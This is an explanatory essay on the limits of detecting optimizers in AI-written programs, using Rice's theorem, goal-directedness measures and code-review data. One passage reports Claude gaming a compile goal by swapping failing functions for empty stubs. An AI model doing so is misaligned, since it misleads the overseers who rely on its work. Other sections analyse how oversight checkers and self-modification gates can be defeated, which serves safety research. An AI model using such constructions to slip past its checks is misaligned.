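# Limits on telling whether an AI-written program contains an optimizer

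## Programs written by AI and the question of whether they contain an optimizer

In AI safety research, an optimizer is a program that searches among options for one that scores well on an objective it represents internally. Chess engines and a car's route-planning software are both optimizers. AI systems now write a large share of new software, and people who accept an AI-written program may want to know whether it contains an optimizer and, if so, what its objective is. The question belongs partly to computability theory, the branch of mathematics about what algorithms can and cannot decide, and partly to code review, in which one programmer reads another's changes before they go into use.

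An AI system could write a program that contains an optimizer even if the system has no goals of its own. *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes an operator who asks a text-predicting model how to get a lot of paperclips. The model suggests buying them online. When the operator asks for something more creative, the model returns a short program that calls the model again, has it write code to carry out ideas from a list, and runs that code. The model could produce this program without any hidden motive, because training had shaped it to give good answers, and a program that keeps trying things until paperclips arrive is a good answer. The operator reads the program, understands it without much trouble and decides not to run it. The essay also describes an alternative ending, in which the program runs and spawns further programs that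 reorganize and improve one another to get paperclips.

One commenter complained that the essay presents a strong intuition as an argument, and that no reasonable definitions of agency and optimization power would separate the two in the way the essay requires. The runaway ending does depend on a long series of lucky events, and the essay concedes that the code might simply crash. The first step requires the much weaker assumption that the best available answer to a request is sometimes a program with a goal.

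An older forum post, *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, considers the related possibility that a system that writes software to order might return a design that meets its specification but also has a "bug" that makes it break into other computers. The post argues that this is unlikely because the proposed system would choose every improvement to itself for immediate gain and so could not plan ahead. This argument is only about the system that writes the software, so it doesn't apply to the paperclip case, where that system plans nothing and the program it writes has the goal.

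### Two definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of an optimizer. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Hubinger and colleagues had neural networks in mind, where training might produce an optimizer that nobody asked for, but the definition fits ordinary code just as well. Researchers have since found planning inside a trained network.

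On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, regardless of its outputs. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle well but runs no search, because its designer already did the searching. They also admit in a footnote that their real worry is a system that coherently pursues an unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

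A second tradition, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, looks only at behavior. Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes an early formal version by Orseau and colleagues, which calculates the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device". On this view, a program's behavior is goal-directed if we can predict its outputs well by assuming it pursues some goal, whatever happens inside it.

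MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number. Pick a candidate goal, in the form of a utility function. For every level of success that an agent with that goal could reach, construct the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. Find which of these policies best predicts what the system really does. Then subtract the score that blind guessing would have earned. For a single decision with n options the measure is

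score = max over π′ of E[ log π′(decision) − log(1/n) ],

where π′ ranges over those maximally random policies and E is the average over the system's actual behavior. Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, with equal chance. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50. A coin flip manages −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the most that a two-way choice allows, and one that moves at random scores zero.

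A system's goal-directedness score depends heavily on what the observer measures. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, given a rich enough set of utility functions, every deterministic system, even a bottle cap, is perfectly goal-directed toward doing exactly what it does. The observer therefore has to choose outcomes that matter, such as where the cheese ends up. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behavioral tests nor inspection of internal states can settle whether a system aims at one goal or a more finely specified one, so neither gives an objective measure. This objection is strongest when the observer is trying to identify which goal a program has. It is easier to tell whether code steps through options and scores them, at least when the code is short.

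### Three programs for one warehouse robot

A warehouse robot, for example, might move around a floor of 16 squares, where racks block passage between some neighboring squares but leave every square reachable. A program receives the robot's current square and its destination, and returns a list of moves. There are 16 × 16 = 256 possible requests, counting those where the robot is already at its destination. A programmer could write this program in at least three ways.

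- **The table.** The program stores 256 routes, one for each pair of start and end, and looks up the right one.
- **The search.** The program works the route out afresh each time by breadth-first search. It lists the squares one move from the start, then those two moves away, and so on until it reaches the destination, and then traces its steps back. Because it visits nearer squares first, the first route it finds is a shortest one.
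- **The interpreter.** The program opens a data file and carries out whatever instructions the file contains.

Suppose the programmer filled the table by running the search once on each of the 256 pairs and saving the answers. The table and the search now return the same route for every request. Any purely behavioral measure must give them the same score, and a high one, since "it is trying to reach the destination by the shortest route" predicts both of them perfectly. Yet only the search is an optimizer. The table is the bottle cap: the optimizing took place earlier, in another program. (A purist might object that breadth-first search never compares the lengths of two routes, and that its preference for short ones is buried in the order of its visits. But it holds the destination in memory and tests each square against it, which is explicit enough for most purposes.)

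The two definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. A program that finds the shortest route, discards it and moves the robot at random contains a search but scores zero for goal-directed behavior. A more troubling variant uses the table until some date next year, then starts searching for routes to a different destination. No test that keeps the clock at this year's date could distinguish it from the plain table. MacDermott and colleagues say of their own measure that a lack of evidence for a goal is weak evidence that there is none.

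The interpreter uses the table or runs the search, depending on which is in the data file, so a reviewer can't tell whether the program will optimize without looking at that file. A reviewer can read every line of the interpreter and find no fault without learning where the robot will go. The paperclip program has the same problem, because its few lines are easy to follow but what it does depends on text that a model will supply later.

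### Properties, checkers and two kinds of error

A property of a program is behavioral if it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and structural if it depends on how the program computes those outputs. (Logicians say extensional and intensional.) "Never sends the robot through square 7" is behavioral, while "contains a search" is structural. Two programs with identical outputs can have different structural properties. For the table and the search, a tester can settle any behavioral question by running all 256 requests, but the outputs won't show whether the program searches. Timing the runs might give a hint, because the search takes longer when the destination is far away, but adding a few delays to the table would remove it. Most programs accept too many inputs to try them all, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide a nontrivial behavioral property for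 every program.

A checker is any procedure that reads a program and either approves or rejects it. If programs are required to contain no optimizer, a miss is the approval of a program that contains one, and a false alarm is the rejection of a program that doesn't. A checker is sound if it produces no misses and complete if it produces no false alarms.

It is easy to make a checker sound or complete if it doesn't have to be both. A checker that rejects every program is sound, and one that approves every program is complete. A checker that approves only programs consisting of a single lookup in a fixed table is also sound. It approves the first warehouse program and rejects the second, but it would also reject a program that adds up an invoice. Loosening the rule to approve any program without loops would make the checker unsound, because a program can search without a loop. With only 16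 squares, a patient programmer or an AI system can write out every comparison in the search individually.

No checker is both sound and complete for all programs. That limit applies to an infinite class of programs, and it doesn't prevent a reviewer from telling what the warehouse table does. Whether a check would take too much work is a separate question, and the answer may depend simply on the number of lines.

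### How much code there is to read

People usually check AI-written code, and the amount of it has become a problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged into production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because it excludes scripts and experiments. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic rightly warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines, and the company reports that human review has become a new bottleneck. The share of AI-written code is lower outside the AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported in January on a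 study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions it examined from the United States on GitHub.

One project illustrates the scale of AI-written code. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and until this year it was written mostly in the language Zig, with 535,496 lines of code excluding comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had Claude translate it into another language, Rust, between 3 and 14 May. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. One engineer supervised the work. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in eleven eight-hour days, a person would have to read about 190 lines a minute without a break.

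Sumner did not try. He had two more copies of Claude review each piece of new code, with instructions to assume it was wrong. He checked that these reviewers were catching discrepancies, read a lot of the code himself beside the Zig original, and relied on a test suite with over a million assertions. He counts 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that did necessary work sat inside a check that Rust removes from release builds. That is a respectable record, but a translation is about the easiest kind of program to review. Sumner had the original code and a thorough set of existing tests to check against, which a new program written from a one-sentence request would not have.

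*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes per reviewer doubled. Within months, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Reversals of merged changes stayed flat, so ordinary quality does not seem to have collapsed. But this is little evidence that the programs contain no optimizers, because developers have no reason to revert a program that does what they asked, even if it contains one.

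Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who answered the question, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Developers who used AI to help with review reported no less difficulty in keeping up. The shift may well be a sensible use of scarce attention, but it leaves fewer people reading code in enough detail to tell the warehouse table from the warehouse search.

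### Which optimizers matter

A checker that found every optimizer would constantly flag harmless programs. Spreadsheets have solvers, databases search for the most efficient way to answer a query, and compilers search for faster arrangements of instructions. Hubinger and colleagues single out optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world. These differ from the warehouse search in the breadth of their objectives and in how they can act. The objective "reach square 12 in the fewest moves" concerns only 16 squares, while "get more paperclips" concerns anything that could be made into a paperclip or used to buy one. The warehouse search can only return a list of moves, whereas the paperclip program can run any code that a model writes.

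The Bun project contained an intermediate case. After the first draft, Sumner asked Claude to write a workflow, a program that directs other copies of Claude, to fix all of the roughly 16,000 compiler errors. An AI system therefore wrote a program with a goal, on request, and the program mostly did good work. But Claude, told to get the code to compile, also began taking a shortcut by replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which do compile. Sumner noticed and added a rule for the reviewers, and a few hours later the replacements had stopped. The objective was narrow, Sumner was watching the code repository that held the results, and he lost about an afternoon to the mistake.

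The code of a search routine may not show which sort of optimizer it belongs to. Breadth-first search takes a starting point, a rule for listing the next options and a test for success. If the options are moves between squares, it can steer a robot. If they are possible bank transfers or emails, and the result goes to something that sends them, the same twenty lines are part of a program that can move money or contact people. A reviewer who looked only at those lines would see no difference between the two programs.

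## Testing what a program does: Rice's theorem

Suppose a company sells a checker for AI-written code that reads any program, always finishes, and returns "yes" if the program's behavior is goal-directed and "no" if it isn't. The customer defines "goal-directed", and the definition can be any precisely stated property of a program's behavior. One customer might require a minimum score on the measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed. Another, who owns warehouses, might use a cruder definition and count a program as goal-directed if it returns a shortest route for every request.

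No such checker can exist for either of these definitions, or for almost any other. This follows from Rice's theorem, whose proof relies on a problem that sounds much easier, that of telling whether a program will ever stop.

The warehouse owner's definition is easier to work with, but the router needs a more open-ended task, so it will now accept a map as well as a start and a destination. A map can have any number of squares, so there are infinitely many possible requests. Breadth-first search still works, but no table could hold an answer to every request.

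### The halting problem

A program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes will halt if it finds one and otherwise run forever. The halting problem is to decide, given any program's code and an input, whether the program eventually halts on that input. A tester who runs a halting program for long enough will see it halt, but if a program is still running after a year, the tester knows only that it doesn't halt within a year. The halting problem is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that some algorithm confirms every yes but may run forever when the answer is no. It is also undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in finite time for every program and input.

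The halting problem is hard because some programs run forever without repeating themselves. For example, a search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes would do this if no such number existed. Simple endless loops are easier. As Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, an observer can recognize a repeating loop when it occurs.

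The usual proof assumes that somebody has written a procedure H that always finishes and correctly reports whether program p halts on input x.

1. Write a new program q, which takes the code of a program p as its input. It uses H to find out whether p halts when p receives its own code as input.
2. If H returns yes, q goes into an endless loop. If H returns no, q halts at once. On the input p, therefore, q always does the opposite of what p does on that input.
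3. Now run q on its own code. By step 2, it halts if and only if it doesn't halt.

This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. A program can validly take its own code as input; for example, a program that counts words can count the words in its own source file.

Hamkins and Nenu show that Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks generally credit with the result, contains neither the halting problem nor this proof. Turing's machines are designed to run forever, printing the digits of a real number, and the word "halt" does not appear in the paper. Turing proved that no procedure can decide whether a machine will print infinitely many digits, and derived from this that no procedure can decide whether a machine will ever print a particular symbol, such as 0. The second problem is very nearly the halting problem, since a programmer can make any program print a special symbol just before it stops.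 The self-reference argument appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

### What Rice proved

Rice's theorem extends this result from halting to nearly everything that programs do. It concerns partial functions, which may be undefined for some inputs. Every program computes a partial function. If the program halts on an input, the function's value is the program's output, and if the program runs forever, the function is undefined for that input. The partial computable functions are those that some program computes. Many programs compute the same function, because renaming a variable or adding a pointless line does not change any output.

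A behavioral property is a set of partial computable functions. For example, "returns a shortest route for every request" is the set of all functions that do so. Let P be any set of partial computable functions that is neither empty nor the set of all of them. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can take the code of an arbitrary program and decide whether the function the program computes belongs to P.

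Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the theorem in terms of the sets of numbers that programs can list, but the content is the same. His informal summary was that there is no general method for getting any information at all about such a set from a program that lists it.

### The proof, with a warehouse router

Suppose the company's checker works, and that the warehouse owner has set it to look for programs that return a shortest route for every request. Take any program T and any input I. They need have nothing to do with warehouses. Put them into the following program, the delayed router:

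```
route(map, start, destination):
    run T on I and discard the result
    return breadth_first_search(map, start, destination)
```

If T halts on I, the delayed router gets past its first line, searches as usual, and returns a shortest route for every request. The wait may be very long, but it doesn't change which function the router computes. If T never halts on I, the delayed router never gets past its first line on any request, so it computes the function that is undefined everywhere. So the delayed router has the property exactly when T halts on I.

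We now give the delayed router to the checker without running it. Writing the router is quick even if T would run forever, because it only requires pasting T and I into a template. By assumption the checker finishes, and it returns "yes" exactly when T halts on I. The same steps work for every T and I, so the checker and the template together would solve the halting problem. Since no program can solve the halting problem, the checker cannot exist. This kind of argument, called a reduction, proves that one problem is at least as hard as another by showing that a solver for the first would also solve the second.

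Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If T is the search through the even numbers, the checker would have to settle this conjecture to judge about twenty lines of routing software.

The proof works with any program X in place of the breadth-first search, because "run T, then do X" behaves like X exactly when T halts. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem to whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They assume that a precise test of the model's outputs already exists, so they don't have to define alignment, but the question is still undecidable.

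### The program that never answers

The reduction used the fact that a program that never returns a route doesn't return shortest routes. But a program that never outputs anything does have some other properties. For example, it never sends the robot through square 7, because it never sends the robot anywhere. Whoever defines goal-directedness has to decide whether such a program qualifies, because P is a set, and the function that is undefined everywhere either belongs to it or doesn't.

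If the function belongs to P, the reduction instead needs an X that lacks the property, such as a router that takes the robot through square 7 on every trip that allows it. "Run T, then do X" now lacks the property exactly when T halts, so a "no" from the checker would reveal that T halts. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves the general theorem by treating these two cases in turn. A suitable X exists in both cases because P contains some functions but not all.

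The company can't avoid the choice by adding a third answer, "not applicable", for programs that never output anything. The checker would have to recognize those programs, and "never outputs anything" is also a behavioral property that some programs have and others lack, so by the same theorem no algorithm can decide it.

### What each condition does

The property must be **behavioral**, meaning that it depends only on the function a program computes. This ensures that the delayed router shares the property with the ordinary one whenever T halts, as the proof requires. "Has fewer than 100 lines" and "halts within five steps on input 0" depend on more than the function, and a checker can decide them by counting lines or running the program for five steps. "Contains a search" is also a structural property, so Rice's theorem as it stands does not cover Hubinger and colleagues' definition of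 an optimizer, although stronger versions of the theorem extend to some structural properties.

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that this gap doesn't matter for AI safety, because safety is about what a system does, not its source code. That fairly describes what people ultimately care about, but a reviewer looking for an optimizer has to distinguish programs like the warehouse table and the warehouse search, which do exactly the same thing.

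Rice's theorem covers only **non-trivial** properties, which some programs have and others lack. If every program has a property, or none does, a checker can always be right by returning the same answer every time. This exception can matter in practice, because with a rich enough choice of utility functions, MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives even a bottle cap a perfect score. A checker for such a definition could be perfectly accurate, but it would be useless because it would give every program the same answer.

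**All programs.** Only an infinite collection of questions can be undecidable, so the term doesn't apply to whether one particular program has a property. The program either has it or doesn't, and either an algorithm that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Gumbau Mezquita's preprint is imprecise when it describes the alignment of a single advanced system as undecidable. *Machines that halt* correctly emphasizes that the result is about an "arbitrary" program.

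A checker may do better if it only has to handle some programs, but the restriction has to exclude constructions like the delayed router. Limiting the number of requests does not exclude them. In the single-warehouse example with 256 requests, the program "run T on I, then look up the route in the table" still has the property exactly when T halts.

Nor is it enough to know that every program halts. *design implement and verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a neat example. A function adds two numbers, a and b, but first it runs some hidden program for a steps. If the hidden program has halted by then, the function returns a + b − 1, and otherwise it returns a + b. It always finishes, and it adds correctly for all numbers exactly when the hidden program never halts. A similar trick works for routing, in what might be called the capped router:

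```
route(map, start, destination):
    run T on I for as many steps as the map has squares
    if T has halted: return a route with a needless detour
    otherwise: return breadth_first_search(map, start, destination)
```

The capped router answers every request, and its routes are all shortest routes exactly when T never halts on I. A checker that could judge all programs that always halt could judge this one, and would solve the halting problem. Rice proved a version of this in 1953 for the set of values that a program outputs, so the title of Melo and colleagues' paper slightly overstates what halting achieves. The property is decidable for machines that halt if their inputs are also limited in length, because a checker can then run the machine on every input. The paper's preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), counts 2^L possible inputs of L bits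 and acknowledges that trying them all is impractical. The 256 warehouse requests need only 8 bits, but at 300 bits there are more inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a checker that flips coins and is right at least two times out of three on every program is just as impossible as one that is always correct. If the checker finishes however the coins fall, it can encounter only finitely many sequences of flips on any given program. A program that flips no coins could then work through every sequence, calculate the exact probability of a "yes", and return the more likely answer. That program would always be correct, which Rice's theorem rules out.

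Rice's theorem applies only to checkers required to be correct on every program. A checker that fails on some programs doesn't contradict the theorem, though it must fail on infinitely many. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove this in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, while studying filters for the output of language models. If a checker made only finitely many mistakes, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect. By the same reasoning, a sound checker for an undecidable property must reject infinitely many programs that have it. Those programs could still be a small share of the total, just as multiples of a trillion are a small share of the whole numbers even though there are infinitely many of them. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem gives no minimum for the average error rate.

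### A program that contains its own checker

The reduction proves that the checker must fail on some program but doesn't identify one. A second proof constructs such a program. Moser and colleagues considered an automated gate that accepts or rejects changes an AI agent proposes to itself, but the same construction works for the warehouse router. The router begins by running the checker on the router's own code. If the checker returns "yes, this program finds shortest routes", the router goes into an endless loop. If the checker returns "no", the router finds shortest routes. Either answer is wrong. In the original setting, the proposed change is "good if rejected and bad if accepted".

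The construction requires a program that can obtain its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that one exists. A simple example is a quine, a program that prints its own source code.

Anyone with a copy of the checker could follow this recipe, though a human reviewer would surely wonder why a router contains a complete program-analysis tool. The company could ban programs that contain the checker, but the checker could be rewritten. Computing the same function as the checker is another non-trivial behavioral property, so no rule could catch every rewritten version without also catching programs that compute something else.

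The proof assumes that the checker always finishes. Moser and colleagues note that it uses this assumption only to ensure that the self-checking router halts when it is supposed to. Without the assumption, the contradiction disappears, because the checker could run forever on the router. The router would then never return a route, and the checker would have given no wrong answer. The proof therefore leaves open whether a checker could confirm every program with the property if it were allowed to run forever on the rest.

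### What running a program can confirm

Suppose some algorithm confirms every program that has a certain behavioral property and no program that lacks it. Then, by the Rice–Shapiro theorem, a function has the property if and only if some finite part of the function has it. A finite part is a finite list of the function's inputs with their outputs.

In 1953, Rice described a procedure that starts with a list of finite sets, runs a program, and confirms the program once its outputs include every element of one of those sets. He correctly conjectured that no procedure could confirm anything that this kind of procedure couldn't. Reading the code therefore doesn't help a method that has to work for every program, because a tester could confirm the same behavior by running the program and waiting.

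A tester can confirm some properties of a program by running it. One run is enough to confirm that the program returns a particular route on a particular map. To confirm that it sends the robot through square 7 on at least one map, the tester has to run it on all the maps in rotation, a few steps at a time, so that an endless run on one map doesn't hold up the others.

By contrast, no algorithm can confirm every program that returns a shortest route for every request. The theorem rules this out because any finite part of such a program's function covers only finitely many maps, and a function defined on only those maps doesn't return a route for every request. The capped router shows the problem directly. If T halts after a million and one steps, the capped router returns shortest routes on every map of up to a million squares and a detour on every larger one, so a tester who stopped at a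 million squares would find no fault. A method that could confirm every correct router would confirm the capped router if T never halts, and running T would confirm that T halts if it does. One of these two procedures would always finish, so running them side by side would solve the halting problem.

If a program always halts, a tester can confirm that it fails to return shortest routes by trying one map after another, since a faulty program will eventually return a bad route. But an arbitrary program can also fail by running forever, and the theorem rules out any general way of confirming failure. The function that is undefined everywhere fails to return shortest routes. If failure were confirmable, every function that has this empty function as a finite part would also have to fail. But every function has it as a finite part, including the function computed by a program that always returns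 shortest routes.

| Property | Can an algorithm confirm every yes? | Can an algorithm confirm every no? | Every no, if the program always halts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns this route on this map | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sends the robot through square 7 on some map | Yes | No | No |
| Never sends the robot through square 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Returns a shortest route for every request | No | No | Yes |

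A reviewer worried about harm usually wants to establish a property like the one in the third row, that the program never does a certain thing. Running the program can expose a violation, but it can't show in general that there are none.

Whether testing can confirm that a program is goal-directed depends on how the customer defines the term. If it means reaching a minimum score on one warehouse's 256 requests, the property depends on only 256 outputs, so a tester can confirm it for any program that reaches that score. If it means that the program will pursue its goal wherever anyone installs it, the property is an "every request" property, and no number of tests can confirm it.

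### What remains possible

Rice noted that his theorem leaves particular cases open: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) adds a similar caution after stating the theorem. The ordinary search router is an example. No finite set of tests could confirm that it returns a shortest route on every map, but a short proof based on the order in which it visits squares does. The proof covers infinitely many maps at once because it relies on how this particular program works. People disagree about how reassuring such examples are. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, treats them as quite reassuring.

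A customer can also accept only programs from a class that excludes constructions like the delayed router. Melo and colleagues recommend a version of this for AI, which starts with components proven to have a property and combines them only by operations that preserve it. The resulting class is still infinite, and every program in it has the property. The customer would have to reject any program outside the class, even a good one.

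The company could instead sell a checker with a third answer, "don't know". Rice's theorem allows such a checker to always finish and to be right whenever it answers yes or no. By the same argument about a list of corrections, it must answer "don't know" for infinitely many programs. How much this matters depends on which programs they are. It would hardly affect the warehouse owner if they were mostly routers with Goldbach's conjecture in the first line.

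The easiest option is to ask a question that a time-limited test can answer. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be both sound and complete if it runs each proposal for a limited time and compares a score that depends only on what happened within that time. The guarantee then covers only that score. They also construct a series of changes to a program in which every change raises the limited score and lowers the true one. If a warehouse owner accepted new routers based on one-minute tests on small maps, every update could improve the test result while making the robots in the largest warehouse take longer routes.

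## Testing how a program works: stronger versions of Rice's theorem

Suppose the company withdraws its behavioral checker and offers a structural one, which reports whether a program searches. The warehouse table and the warehouse search return the same 256 routes, so the new checker has to give different answers for two programs that behave identically. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, and some structural properties, such as the number of lines, are easy to check. Whether searching is also easy to check depends on exactly what the customer wants to know.

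### Fox's objection

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Matthew Fox argues that earlier authors misapplied Rice's theorem to AI. He calls any set of programs a trait, and he calls behavioral traits semantic and structural traits syntactic. Having exactly n internal states is a syntactic trait of a Turing machine, so Rice's theorem doesn't cover it, and a checker can decide it by counting the states.

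Fox thinks most of the traits people want in an AI system are syntactic. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each query, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good the answers were. A driverless bus with less than a second to avoid a crash is not moral if its program takes too long to decide. And a program that writes a secret into its memory, erases it and then does its job has leaked the secret to anyone watching the memory, even if its output is harmless. In each case, a program without the fault could compute the same function. Fox therefore rejects a 2021 paper's conclusion, based on Rice's theorem, that containment and intelligence are undecidable. He concedes that containment is undecidable if it depends only on a program's outputs, as that paper assumed, so this part of the dispute is about how to define containment.

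Fox supports the argument with a proposition about time, memory and similar resources. A trait is time-bounded if every program that has it finishes on every input within some computable limit, which may grow with the length of the input. The proposition is that any time-bounded trait that at least one program has is syntactic. Suppose a program has the trait, and the limit for some input is 1,000 steps. Adding 2,000 pointless steps at the beginning produces a program that computes the same function but exceeds the limit, so it lacks the trait. Fox conjectures that intelligence, morality and superintelligence are all time-bounded, which would make them syntactic.

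A structural trait can still be undecidable, as Fox warns. For example, the trait "returns a shortest route for every request and has an even number of lines" is structural, because adding a blank line removes it without changing what the program does. But a checker for this trait could also check the routing alone, if a blank line were first added to every program with an odd number of lines. Rice's theorem rules out a checker for the routing alone. Fox's own example is a Turing machine that has a fixed number of states and always halts, although his proof rules out only a single checker that works for every number of states.

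Fox also proves that a trait is undecidable if it consists of every program for one or more functions, plus a finite number of other programs. The proof uses the familiar argument that a list of corrections would turn a checker for the whole trait into a checker for its semantic part. He suggests using this result to settle whether intelligence is undecidable. But the result can't apply if intelligence is time-bounded, as he conjectures, because every function has some programs that are too slow to belong to a time-bounded trait.

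### What "contains an optimizer" could mean

The simplest structural checker has a library of known search routines and reports any program whose text includes one of them. This property is decidable because checking it only requires comparing texts. But the checker would flag a program whose search routine never runs, perhaps because a programmer replaced it with a table and left the old code in place. It would also miss any search that isn't in the library, such as one an AI system devised for that program. The company can't fix this by adding everything equivalent to a listed routine, because "computes the same function as breadth-first search" is a behavioral property.

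The customer might instead ask whether a listed routine **runs** on at least one input. This question is closer to what a reviewer wants to know, but it is undecidable. The proof again uses the delayed router, which runs a program T on an input I and then searches, so its search begins if and only if T halts on I.

T might contain a listed routine of its own, which would spoil the argument, so we first translate T into very simple instructions. *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2022) shows that a program can compute anything computable using only instructions that set a variable to zero, copy it, add one to it or test whether two values are equal. It also proves that, even for programs this simple, no algorithm can decide whether a program ever reaches a given line, or whether a variable can ever be zero at that line, which a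 tool that looks for divisions by zero would need to determine.

The delayed router may run forever, and a customer might hope that the problem disappears for programs that always answer. It doesn't. For the single warehouse with 16 squares, consider a router that also receives the number of days since its installation:

```
route(day, start, destination):
    run T on I for as many steps as the number of the day
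    if T has halted: return breadth_first_search(start, destination)
    otherwise: return table[start, destination]
```

The programmer filled the table by running the search, so this dated router always halts and returns the same routes every day, whatever T is. It searches on some day exactly when T halts on I. If T halts after 40,000 steps, for example, the router will use its table for more than a century before it first searches. A checker that could tell whether a listed routine ever runs would therefore solve the halting problem, even if it only had to work on programs that always halt and all compute the same function.

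This question is semi-decidable. A tester can run the program on all inputs in rotation, log which routines start, and eventually see a listed routine if one ever runs, but no general procedure can confirm that none will. The log can settle the question when a program always halts and has few inputs. If it accepts only the 256 warehouse requests, for example, 256 logged runs are enough to determine whether it uses a listed search, which its outputs could never show.

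Comparing texts is also useful here. A program that doesn't load or create more code can run a listed routine only if that routine is in its text. For such programs, a checker that rejects every text containing a listed routine is sound. Its false alarms are the programs that contain a search but never run it.

The same construction applies to the program that leaks a secret through its memory. The program "run T on I, write the secret, then erase it" puts the secret in memory exactly when T halts. Fox suspects that containment in this stricter sense is undecidable, and this construction supports him better than his own evidence, which comes from role-playing games. In three games out of five, Eliezer Yudkowsky, acting as a confined AI, persuaded human gatekeepers to release him. Those games test whether people can keep an AI confined, and they are weak evidence about what an algorithm can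 decide.

A customer who cares only about results might ask whether a program is equivalent to one that searches. Taken literally, this is true of every program, because adding a short search and discarding its result produces a searcher that computes the same function, so the checker could always answer yes. The question is no longer trivial if the customer names a particular searcher, such as the shortest-route program. But it is then about the program's behavior, so Rice's theorem applies, and the warehouse table counts as an optimizer because it returns the right routes.

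### Properties that depend on running time

Mathematicians had extended Rice's theorem to some structural properties well before Fox wrote, though he cites none of this work. Baldan and colleagues describe a version that Asperti published in 2008. It concerns sets of programs in which membership depends only on the function a program computes and the rate at which its running time grows. Two running times grow at the same rate if, for large inputs, each is at most a constant multiple of the other.

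Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, produce the same sorted list, but for a list of n items insertion sort takes time proportional to n² in the worst case, and merge sort takes time proportional to n log n. For a million items, that is roughly a trillion steps for insertion sort and 20 million for merge sort. "Sorts lists in time proportional to n log n" is a structural property because merge sort has it and insertion sort doesn't, even though their outputs are the same.

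Asperti's theorem is that no algorithm can decide a set of this kind unless it contains every program or none. The delayed router shows why, with merge sort in place of the route search. Running T on I takes the same number of steps however long the list is, so if T halts, the delay adds only a constant to the running time. The delayed program then still sorts in time proportional to n log n. If T doesn't halt, the program never sorts anything. A checker for the property would therefore reveal whether T halts. (The details depend on the type of computer. The general proof works for Turing machines with a single tape, but it needs an ingredient that machines with several tapes seem to lack.)

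Asperti's theorem covers some of Fox's traits. Suppose a customer counts a program as intelligent if it gives suitable answers and its running time grows no faster than n². Whether a program qualifies depends only on the function it computes and how fast its running time grows, so by the theorem this trait is undecidable, assuming some program has it. Fox is right that Rice's original theorem doesn't apply to such a trait, but he goes too far in concluding that "no version of Rice's theorem can formally forbid" deciding whether a machine has the traits we want.

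The set of programs that meet a deadline in steps or seconds, however, isn't closed in Asperti's sense. If one program meets the deadline, another that takes twice as long may miss it, even though their running times grow at the same rate. Baldan and colleagues acknowledge that exact running times, such as "finishes in n² + 2 steps", hardly fit their more general framework, though they don't prove that fitting them is impossible.

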